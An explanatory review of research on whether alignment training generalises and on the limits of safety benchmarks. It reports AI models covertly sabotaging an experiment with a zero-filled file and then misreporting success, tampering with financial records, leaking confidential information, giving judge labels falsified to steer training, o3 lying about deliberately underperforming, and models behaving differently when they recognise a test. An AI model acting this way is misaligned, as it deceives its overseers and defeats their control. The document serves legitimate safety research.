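Tuning on a benchmark can also produce improvements that generalise. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, then repeatedly tested and refined them to raise scores on safety benchmarks. Anthropic then tested the best method for each of ten failures on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits, and reports that the improvements carried over. The agents used the benchmarks to choose between methods, and weren't allowed to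 copy good behaviour from a stronger model. This may be why the improvements generalised better than those from training on imitation honeypots. Anthropic cautions that audits are only proxies for real misbehaviour and that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on imitation honeypots. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on the test itself, Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action on only two of about 52,000 prompts. The prompts came from an expanded set of scenarios that covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing a user for crimes.

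So many prompts leave little doubt about the rate in these scenarios, but they are all variants of a few basic situations.

Kutasov and colleagues later found that in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the imitation honeypots. The comparison fits their argument, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because Opus 4.5 is a different model and Anthropic had also improved other parts of its training.

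Sonnet 4.5 had also become better behaved outside the honeypots, though by less than its near-zero blackmail rate suggested. Anthropic's automated audits found large improvements over earlier Claude models in every category of harmful independent action they measured. The honeypot training may have had little to do with these improvements.

### Whether the models recognised the test

A model may also avoid blackmail because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this effect in 2025 by telling Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was a test or real. In 500 runs, the model labelled the situation a test 64.8% of the time and real 21.4%. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs it labelled a test and 55.1% of those it labelled real. The difference doesn't prove that recognising the test prevented blackmail, because what a model writes about its situation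 may not reflect what determines its behaviour.

Anthropic obtained more direct evidence from Sonnet 4.5's activations. During the later stages of training, internal features associated with fake or fictional content became much more active when the model read honeypot scenarios. When the researchers suppressed some representations linked to evaluation awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Even in the worst case, it misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. They concluded that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on certain tests.

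In a later experiment on the original blackmail scenario, suppressing evaluation awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%, according to Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. That is well below the rates of the Claude 4 models, but it means the model scored zero partly because the test was artificial.

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but it considered the score of Haiku 4.5, the first of these models, unreliable. When it released the model, it chose not to report full results on the expanded scenarios. In a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 often said it was being tested, that the test consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, and that the company did not trust the results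 to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

The problem has grown since then. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations appear to largely differ between tests and real use. So far, the company has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Searching for new failures in summer 2026

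If developers have trained models against a known scenario, they can learn more from new ones. Lynch and colleagues wrote simulated deployments, ran them with an automated auditor called Petri and read the transcripts for signs of serious misbehaviour. They describe four types of failure:

- An AI research agent secretly sabotages an experiment it objects to.
- An agent helps a company founder hide fraud.
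- A judge gives a false label because it dislikes what the label will be used for.
- An agent coaches an employee to leak confidential information.

In the sabotage scenario, a team at an AI company plans to remove some of a model's internal representations related to introspection. The agent has objected that this would harm the model, but the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the training program would load a file from a temporary folder without checking it. It put a file full of zeros there, so the training ran normally but removed nothing. It then reported that the run had completed successfully, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

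In the fraud scenario, a founder who is closing his company has paid himself $35,000. He asks the agent to change the financial records before investors can see them. In the leak scenario, an agent believes its company has published a misleading safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter.

The table shows the number of runs out of 20 in which each model misbehaved in these three scenarios. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified the transcripts. The last column counts only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside the company, so it excludes runs in which the model only coached an employee to do so.

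| Model | Covert sabotage | Open but unauthorised intervention | Tampering with records | Leaking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
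| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of its 20 sabotage runs, 11 times covertly. Its output described the scenario as a possible test in 12 runs, more often than any other model's, but it acted covertly only slightly more often in those runs (7 of 12) than in the rest (4 of 8).

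### Why the rates don't rank the models

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly by testing versions on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, looking for ones that produced interesting failures. A scenario developed with Grok 4.3 might have made Grok look worse and Gemini better. The researchers also changed the leak scenario, and Claude Opus 4.5 had leaked more often in earlier versions.

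Twenty runs are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. For 11 covert sabotages in 20 runs, the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars gives a range of about 34% to 74% for the long-run rate. A model with no cases in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to 16%.

How the models rank also depends on the scenario. Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with the experiment but tampered with the records in 19 of 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. An average over the scenarios would depend on which failures the researchers happened to find.

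The false-label experiments have a similar limitation, although they provide stronger evidence about cause. Lynch and colleagues gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 falsely labelled the refusals as compliance in 74.4% of cases when told that transcripts labelled non-compliant would be used to train future models not to refuse, and in 3.3% when told that those labelled compliant would be used this way. The transcripts were identical, so the stated consequences must have caused the difference. Judges from other companies gave far fewer false labels, but all the transcripts showed Claude refusing on ethical grounds that other Claude models may be especially likely to defend.

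### What the new failures imply about the training

Anthropic used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* for every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Three of these models, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, interfered with the experiment without permission in 8, 13 and 11 of 20 runs respectively. A model with a perfect blackmail score can still disregard its operator's decisions in other situations.

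The Claude models did tell the team what they had done. This could be a benefit of the training, but most models from other companies were equally open. Lynch and colleagues didn't test Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5, so their results can't show whether the new training made such interference more or less common.

The motive also differs. In the blackmail scenario, the model can save itself or pursue its assigned goal at someone else's expense, whereas in the sabotage and leak scenarios it has reason to think it is preventing harm. Training a model to reason about ethics might do little to stop it from acting without permission when its reasoning favours acting, though neither study tests this directly.

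Anthropic has since faced misbehaviour outside simulations. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The model was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this incident and another to an operational security failure and two problems with the models' alignment, including motivated reasoning.

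## Alignment training tested in unfamiliar settings by OpenAI and others

OpenAI has tried alignment training on many more unfamiliar tasks than Anthropic, which had one broad test besides its honeypots. The results of OpenAI's studies differed widely. In a study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming, the training nearly eliminated one kind of misbehaviour in new environments. In a later study, training on documents about well-behaved AI made no clear difference to how agents acted.

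### Training models not to act covertly

A scheming model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), current models have little opportunity to do serious harm this way, so the researchers measured covert actions, a simpler behaviour in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In one example, OpenAI's o3 had to grade a record of its own earlier work, in which it had underperformed on purpose. In its reasoning, o3 acknowledged this, noted that nobody was monitoring the reasoning, and decided to lie. It then reported that it had not underperformed.

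The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The rules prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and told the model to refuse openly if it couldn't comply. An Apollo researcher described the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*:

1. Put the rules in the prompt and record the model's reasoning and actions.
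2. Keep the runs in which it acted openly and reasoned about the rules.
3. Train the model on those runs, with the rules removed from the prompt.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning that rewards only the actions, to put less pressure on the model to write reasoning that pleases a grader.

The training environments covered one kind of covert action. Each gave the model a task it couldn't complete without breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and say so. Other environments looked almost identical but had an honest solution, so a model that always refused would do badly.

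The tests were much more varied, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments. They included sabotage, deliberate underperformance, misreported facts and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Different researchers had built them using different methods, but they weren't entirely independent of the training, because Apollo built training environments and also led the evaluations.

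| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions by o3, 26 evaluations | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions by o4-mini, 26 evaluations | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The first two rows count only runs in which the model's reasoning included an explicit intention to deceive. People spent days reading the reasoning to check this. Counting based on actions alone would roughly double the rates, according to the talk, but wouldn't change the size of the reduction much.

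In some of the remaining failures, the model never mentioned the rules. In others, it cited the rule against lying and lied anyway. Occasionally it made up a rule, for example by reasoning that the first principle required it to lie.

The researchers also tried to undo or defeat the training. They gave o4-mini a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5, then applied the anti-scheming training. The model became less likely to attempt sabotage and more likely to announce its attempts, but they still found cases of covert sabotage. In another test, they followed the anti-scheming training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using over 100 times as much compute. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate.

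### Honest behaviour or better test recognition

Deception fell by about 55% in the realistic conversations, while covert actions by o3 fell by 97%. OpenAI cautions against comparing the figures directly because the two tests use different methods. It doesn't fully understand why the reduction in deception was smaller, but one possible reason is evaluation awareness.

A model could do well on all 26 evaluations by learning not to deceive anyone, or by learning to avoid deception only when the situation looks like a test of it. New scenarios alone can't rule out the second explanation.

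To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. They took runs in which the model had written that it was being tested, removed those remarks and let it continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they added such remarks to reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. (The talk's transcript gives the first pair of figures as rates of awareness, but the context and OpenAI's own description show that they are rates of covert action.)

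These experiments show that awareness of being tested changes behaviour, but not how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% it explains. A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the awareness that models state in their reasoning. Models wrote that they were being tested in about 2% of runs before training and about 5% afterwards. Even if all of the extra 3% of runs would otherwise have included covert action, stated awareness would account for only 3 points of o3's 12.6-point drop. If awareness lowers the rate of covert action by 11 points, as the first experiment suggests, those runs would account for about 0.3 points.

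The limit doesn't cover awareness that a model never writes down. The researchers also counted only clear statements that the model's alignment or honesty was being tested, and ignored vaguer remarks about simulations. This makes the realistic conversations important evidence. Deception fell in them too, so the training probably taught more than test recognition, but the reduction in real use may be much smaller than thirtyfold.

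Ordinary training can also make models more likely to mention being tested. In another OpenAI model, reinforcement learning without any safety training raised the share of runs that mentioned a test from 2% to 20.6%. On the strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in 54% of Apollo's runs, and the Apollo researcher said he could no longer trust the results.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features of tests from one that uses those features to pursue different objectives when it isn't being tested. The paper argues that the two look the same within the evaluation, so better scores on more tests of the same sort can't separate them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute collected records of models doing real work and used them to distinguish awareness of being tested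 that comes from an artificial environment from awareness that comes from the task itself. A more realistic environment can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable, because a model can reasonably suspect a test when it gets a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to models.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Deliberative alignment trains a model that already behaves like an assistant. Alignment midtraining usually happens before the model has learned to chat, and it uses documents about how AI systems behave, such as those Anthropic generated about Claude's constitution.

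Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about well-behaved AIs makes a model behave better. They gave models with 6.9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which an AI could act well or misbehave, for example by making its successor loyal to itself. For each question in one set, they generated thousands of articles and stories about AIs in similar situations. When about 1% of the training text described AIs acting well, the model chose the bad option on these questions 9% of the time instead of 45%. On questions with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the effect carried over to new subjects in the same format.

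In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI then tried some of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

| Test | Difference between good and bad documents | Compared with no documents |
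|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues | Clear, and smaller on questions without matching documents | Good documents helped, bad ones hurt |
| Seven chat tests | Little difference on five, opposite results on the other two | Both kinds of document helped or made no difference |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

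The chat results are odd because the bad documents didn't make behaviour worse than no documents at all, which would be expected if models imitated the AIs in the documents. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. It also suggests that the documents may have made the model better at recognising tests, but OpenAI didn't check this.

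The agentic tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, as well as some of Apollo's covert-action environments. On these and the chat tests, further reinforcement learning affected the scores more than the documents did. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that more or different documents might work better.

### A more successful version

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got much better results in agentic tests. They first trained the model on documents that discuss a model spec (a document like Claude's constitution) and the reasons behind it, then on ordinary chats that follow the spec.

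A small experiment shows that the documents can influence what a model learns from the chats. The team first trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents about cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. The team then trained both copies on identical chats expressing the preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

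The spec for the safety experiment explained why a model should accept being replaced and why good ends don't justify harmful means. The team tested the models in email-agent scenarios like Anthropic's. Training on both the documents and the chats reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. In a comparison that used the first stage of deliberative alignment instead, the rates were 48% and 14%.

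Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents when it was trained on enough chats that included written reasoning. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to show whether the documents still help at that scale.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | OpenAI's study | *Model Spec Midtraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About the size of o4-mini, not yet trained to chat | Two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, already trained to chat |
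| Documents | Articles and stories about AIs that act well or badly | Discussions of principles and the reasons for them |
| Later training | Maths, coding and reasoning | Chats that demonstrate the principles |
| Agentic tests | Covert actions and impossible coding tasks | An email agent that may be replaced |

The later training is probably the most important difference. Li and colleagues found that training on both the documents and the chats worked much better than training on either alone. OpenAI's models were never trained on the chats, so their results resemble the weaker documents-only condition. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, but the documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour.

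The subject of the tests also matters. The email test and OpenAI's agentic tests were all new in format, but the email test was close in subject to the spec, which dealt directly with self-preservation. OpenAI's tests were mostly about other kinds of misbehaviour. In a blackmail scenario, the one test close to that of Li and colleagues, OpenAI's model did behave better after training on good documents than on bad ones.

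The content of the documents may also have contributed. When Li and colleagues added reasons to a spec made up only of rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused the rules to justify harmful actions in 2% of cases instead of 20%. Adding more detailed rules reduced the figure only to 12%.

The starting model is a less convincing explanation. One of the researchers said in an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the method normally comes before chat training, but that they used chat-trained models for the email test to see whether it could improve production models. A Google DeepMind team working with Gemini 3 Flash suspected that starting from a chat-trained model made midtraining harder, which would have put Li and colleagues at a disadvantage. The DeepMind team went many weeks without a positive result, but eventually training on documents improved behaviour on most of its four safety tests,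 and training on example chats improved it on all four.

### What a few conflicting examples can do

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, varied the later training while keeping the documents the same. They invented a world in which an AI assigns trading crews to voyages. Under its charter, the AI must choose among qualified crews mainly by which has had the fewest voyages, and the charter does not mention cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

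When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the experiment after replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with examples of choosing the cheapest crew against the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In chat, both versions described and endorsed the charter about equally, so researchers who only asked the models about their values would have missed the change.

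The documents also only partly compensated for gaps in the examples. When the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, the model learned those five with or without the documents. Adding the documents raised compliance with the two omitted clauses from 19% to 53%.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a Gemma model that answered without written reasoning, the documents increased charter-following by 34 points after supervised training on examples, but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. This may be another reason for OpenAI's weak results, since its later training included reinforcement learning. But the charter experiments use simple, fictional tasks, mostly with one training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading developers may have better methods.

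### Plotting results against distance

If OpenAI had reported only one held-out score, its midtraining would have looked either successful or useless, depending on the test. Some evaluations still report only one, such as *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), which gives a single held-out gap for each quality it measures.

An invented example shows what such a figure can hide. Suppose two training methods reduce misbehaviour by these percentages in tests progressively less like the training:

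| Method | Nearest test | Second | Third | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| B | 60% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Methods A and B both average a 55% reduction. Method A looks better in a test close to its training, but B is the better choice for an agent deployed in unfamiliar situations. Plotting the reduction against distance from the training tasks would make this clear.

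*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes three ways a test can differ from training: new scenarios from the same benchmark, a different domain, and a different format, such as a move from chat to agents. Format should be considered separately because, as *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out, training a model to behave well in new situations and training it to behave well when connected to tools rest on separate assumptions. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of training was hardly weaker on new subjects, whereas OpenAI found no effect in agentic tests.

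Researchers can also measure distance from a model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) studies models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow set of bad examples. It uses the measure

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

Here h(x) stands for the original model's activations on a test prompt x, and c for its average activations on the training prompts. A prompt that the model represents much like the training prompts has a distance near 0. In all twelve settings tested, more distant prompts produced less misbehaviour after the bad training. Researchers can calculate this distance before training starts, so they can't adjust the order of the tests to suit the results. Researchers have not yet tested whether the distance also predicts how far good behaviour spreads.

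Gains from alignment training sometimes carry over to unfamiliar settings. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and caution. Scores rose by 20 points on held-out conversations of the same kind and by an average of 9 points on 53 independently built evaluations. Of those 53, 30 improved significantly and 3 got significantly worse. A version trained on these traits only in health conversations also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

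Each point on such a plot needs a baseline from an untrained or conventionally trained model, and a measure of evaluation awareness. Apollo's environments covered very different subjects from the anti-scheming training, but may have looked similarly like tests. ChatGPT conversations looked less like tests, and the training helped less there.

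## What a score over known task families says about coverage

Suppose an AI agent resists every attack in a benchmark the size of AgentDyn, which has 560 attack cases in three suites. That score alone doesn't show that the agent is safe on those 560 cases, on further cases of the same kinds, or on kinds of task that nobody has written yet. Each broader conclusion needs a further assumption.

| Claim | What it assumes |
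|---|---|
| Safe on these tasks | The scoring is correct, and users get the same system that the evaluators tested |
| Safe on more tasks from these families | Also that the tested tasks resemble a random sample from their families, and that developers didn't tune on them |
| Safe on families not yet written | Also that the tested families resemble a random sample of all the families that matter |

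Even the narrowest claim can fail when a company changes the model's setup, such as its system prompt. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) put 100 openly harmful prompts to 15 language models. Cohere's Command model gave unsafe answers to 10 of the prompts without a system prompt, but to only one when a system prompt told it to avoid harmful content. A company that tested Command with that system prompt and later removed it could no longer rely on the score.

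### A limit on how many unseen families could fail

For families not yet written, a short calculation shows how much a perfect score can rule out. Let p be the share of all relevant families in which the agent would fail, with failure defined in advance, for example as more than 1% of attacks succeeding. A family drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, and n families drawn independently all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which n passes out of n would happen only 5% of the time:

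(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three families, the limit is 63%, which is 1 minus the cube root of 0.05 (about 0.37). The limit falls to 26% for 10 families, 10% for 28 and 5% for 59. A single failure among 10 families raises the limit from 26% to 39%.

These limits aren't estimates of the failure rate. An agent that passes three families may well pass all the others, but three passes aren't enough to rule out failure in most of them.

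Applying the same formula to 560 independent cases gives a limit of about 0.5%, this time on the share of cases that would fail. But the cases in a suite share tools, data and often the wording of the attack, so a defence that blocks an attack on one shopping task will probably block it on the next. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of similarity by calculating an effective number of cases:

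effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of cases, m is the average number per suite (about 187 in this example), and ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases from the same suite. The effective number of cases falls from 560 when ρ is 0 to three when ρ is 1. Even a ρ of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 29 independent cases, which raises the limit from 0.5% to roughly 10%. A perfect score gives no information about ρ because there are no failures to compare, so evaluators would have to estimate it from weaker systems that fail some of the cases.

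What should count as one family is also unclear, since benchmark designers draw the boundaries. *RACC* (2026) proposes measuring coverage from a model's activations instead. It identifies internal representations related to safety, then calculates how well a set of test prompts activates them. In its experiments, the measure was robust to redundant prompts, which would inflate a simple count. But a test set could activate every identified representation and still miss an unfamiliar kind of harm.

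### New families are not random draws

Researchers don't draw task families at random from a complete list, and they often design new ones to target known weaknesses, as Li and colleagues did with AgentDyn. An agent will therefore tend to look safer on older families than on the next benchmark.

By contrast, an estimate of the risk in ordinary use will tend to be too high if it is based on the new benchmark. Suppose an agent would fail in 5% of the task families that ordinary users bring to it, but researchers looking for weaknesses write ten new families and it fails in five. Treating those ten as typical would give an estimated failure rate of 50%, ten times too high.

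The choice of tested families can also make the formula's limit too low or too high. If developers tuned the agent on those families, passing them is weak evidence about others, and the limit is too low. The limit is probably too high if evaluators made the families unusually hard and developers never tuned on them, because ordinary families are probably easier.

An average over families can also be the wrong measure when someone is attacking the system. If an agent fails in 5% of families, an attacker who tries 20 of them at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one where the agent fails, and can then use it repeatedly.

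### Saturated safety benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, tests of AI capabilities that their designers expected to be challenging for years now saturate within months. Saturation is harder to interpret in safety tests, because developers should be aiming for a near-perfect score. Such a score could mean that models have become safe in the tested area, that developers have tuned on the test, or both.

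When SimpleSafetyTests came out, the best models were already close to saturating it. It has 20 prompts in each of five areas: suicide, self-harm and eating disorders; physical harm; illegal items; scams and fraud; and child abuse. The prompts are blunt requests that almost any application should refuse. In 2023, Claude 2.1 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave no unsafe answers, while Dolly v2, an open model, gave 69. The *SimpleSafetyTests* page in Stanford AIMS's catalogue of AI tests covers 81 models and lists the benchmark as saturated.

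If the prompts were a random sample of blunt requests in these five areas, a perfect score would put an upper limit of 3% on the rate of unsafe answers to similar requests. Within a single area, with only 20 prompts, the limit would be 14%. Even these limits could be too low, because the prompts have been public since 2023 and developers may have tuned on them. For other areas of harm, passing all five areas would give a limit of 45%. Vidgen and colleagues similarly write that a score of 0% unsafe means only that the test found no risks.

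A failure on such an easy test is more informative than a pass. If a model explains how to make a bomb when someone simply asks, its developer doesn't need a broader benchmark to know that its basic safety training is missing or has stopped working.

### AILuminate's hidden prompts

Benchmark designers can make tuning harder by keeping some of the test secret. AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, has a practice set for developers and a hidden official set for grading. MLCommons had three suppliers write prompts in 12 hazard categories, then drew both sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). It published a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request. It also holds prompts in reserve, so that it can rotate them into the official set and look for signs of overfitting.

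MLCommons also keeps its combination of judges secret, because a developer who knew it could use the same judges as a filter and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe system. It prohibits developers from tuning a model to selectively refuse questions on the benchmark's topics, and it can permanently ban systems that break its rules.

The practice and hidden prompts come from one pool, so a model that does much better on the practice prompts has probably overfitted to them. This comparison estimates the effect of reusing prompts separately from the effect of changing the task, which most of the studies of guard models and agent defences couldn't do. Like any random split, it can't detect whether a model depends on features that both sets share, such as the suppliers' style, so scores on the hidden prompts are much weaker evidence about other kinds of prompt.

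The AILuminate benchmark leaves out long conversations, expert attackers and some hazards, such as bias. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted attacks to a particular model would get substantially more unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on the benchmark in standard use, but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreaks.

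An appendix lists ways the MLCommons benchmark could mislead people, along with possible precautions. One risk is that the prompts don't reflect the variety of real use. The appendix lists three precautions for this risk, including collecting prompts from deployed systems, and records that MLCommons had adopted none of them for version 1.0.

MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) describes a newer system for refreshing the prompts and measuring how well they cover the 12 hazard categories. This should make scores within those categories more reliable, but hazards outside them would still go untested. By the formula above, a model that passed all 12 could still fail in up to 22% of other categories.

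Hidden prompts also stop being hidden if evaluators have to send them to a developer's servers. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with MLCommons, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a protected environment.

### AgentHarm's private tasks

Another way to keep test tasks secret is to run them only where the models' developers can't record them. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) did this for some of the tasks in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport. They wrote 110 base tasks in 11 categories and made four versions of each by leaving out details or adding a hint. They kept 132 of the 440 tasks private and ran them only on their own deployments of the models, which don't share inputs with the developers.

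The table gives results without any jailbreak. The harm score is the average grade for carrying out the harmful tasks, with partial credit.

| Model | Harm score, public | Harm score, private | Refusals, public | Refusals, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.2% | 65.5% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 64.9% | 22.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 45.3% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 11.1% | 12.8% | 83.7% | 72.0% |
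| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.7% | 26.1% | 76.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.4% | 15.8% | 85.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 12.0% | 85.2% | 73.5% |

Harm scores on the public and private sets differ by at most 5.4 points, but all four Claude models refused at least 11 points less often on the private tasks. Contamination can't explain this, because the models came out before the benchmark. The private set probably contains only 33 distinct base tasks, so a refusal rate near 70% has a standard error of about 8 points, and chance could account for much of the difference. The private tasks may also differ slightly in kind. When Claude 3 Opus didn't refuse, its average harm score was 72.2% on the public tasks but only 30.8% on the private ones, so many of the additional non-refusals didn't lead to successful harm.

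In these early results, older models refused 12 points more often on the public tasks without having been trained on them, so the same gap in a newer model is not enough to show that its developer trained on those tasks.

The private tasks have the same limitation as AILuminate's hidden prompts, because they share their authors, categories and simulated tools with the public ones. In a separate experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a change of format by rewriting 76 of the base tasks as similar requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% of the chat requests and 88.6% of the agent tasks. A developer who had tested only chat would have overestimated how often either model refused agent tasks.

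### Evaluations drawn from real conversations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, according to the OECD.AI article *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. The report's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists evaluation awareness as a further problem. The report also notes that developers often keep control of key information, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out which task families a developer tuned on.

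System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, contain similar warnings, including one from Anthropic about Claude Haiku 4.5's honeypot results. OpenAI's cards include evaluations called Challenging Prompts, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave in real conversations. These prompts are useful for stress tests but deliberately unrepresentative, so a model's failure rate on them isn't the rate users will see.

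Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative at OpenAI:

1. Draw random conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count how often 20 known kinds occur.
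4. Treat these rates as forecasts, and compare them with the real rates after release.

Sampling what people use ChatGPT for comes much closer to the random draws that the formula assumes, because kinds of task appear in proportion to how often they come up in use, and nobody has to think of the task families in advance.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases that could be compared, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7. The simulation also found a failure that no existing test had targeted, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later analysis showed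 that the simulation would have revealed it before release.

The forecasts were less accurate as estimates of rates. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this underestimate mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they say they have since reduced.

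When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test.

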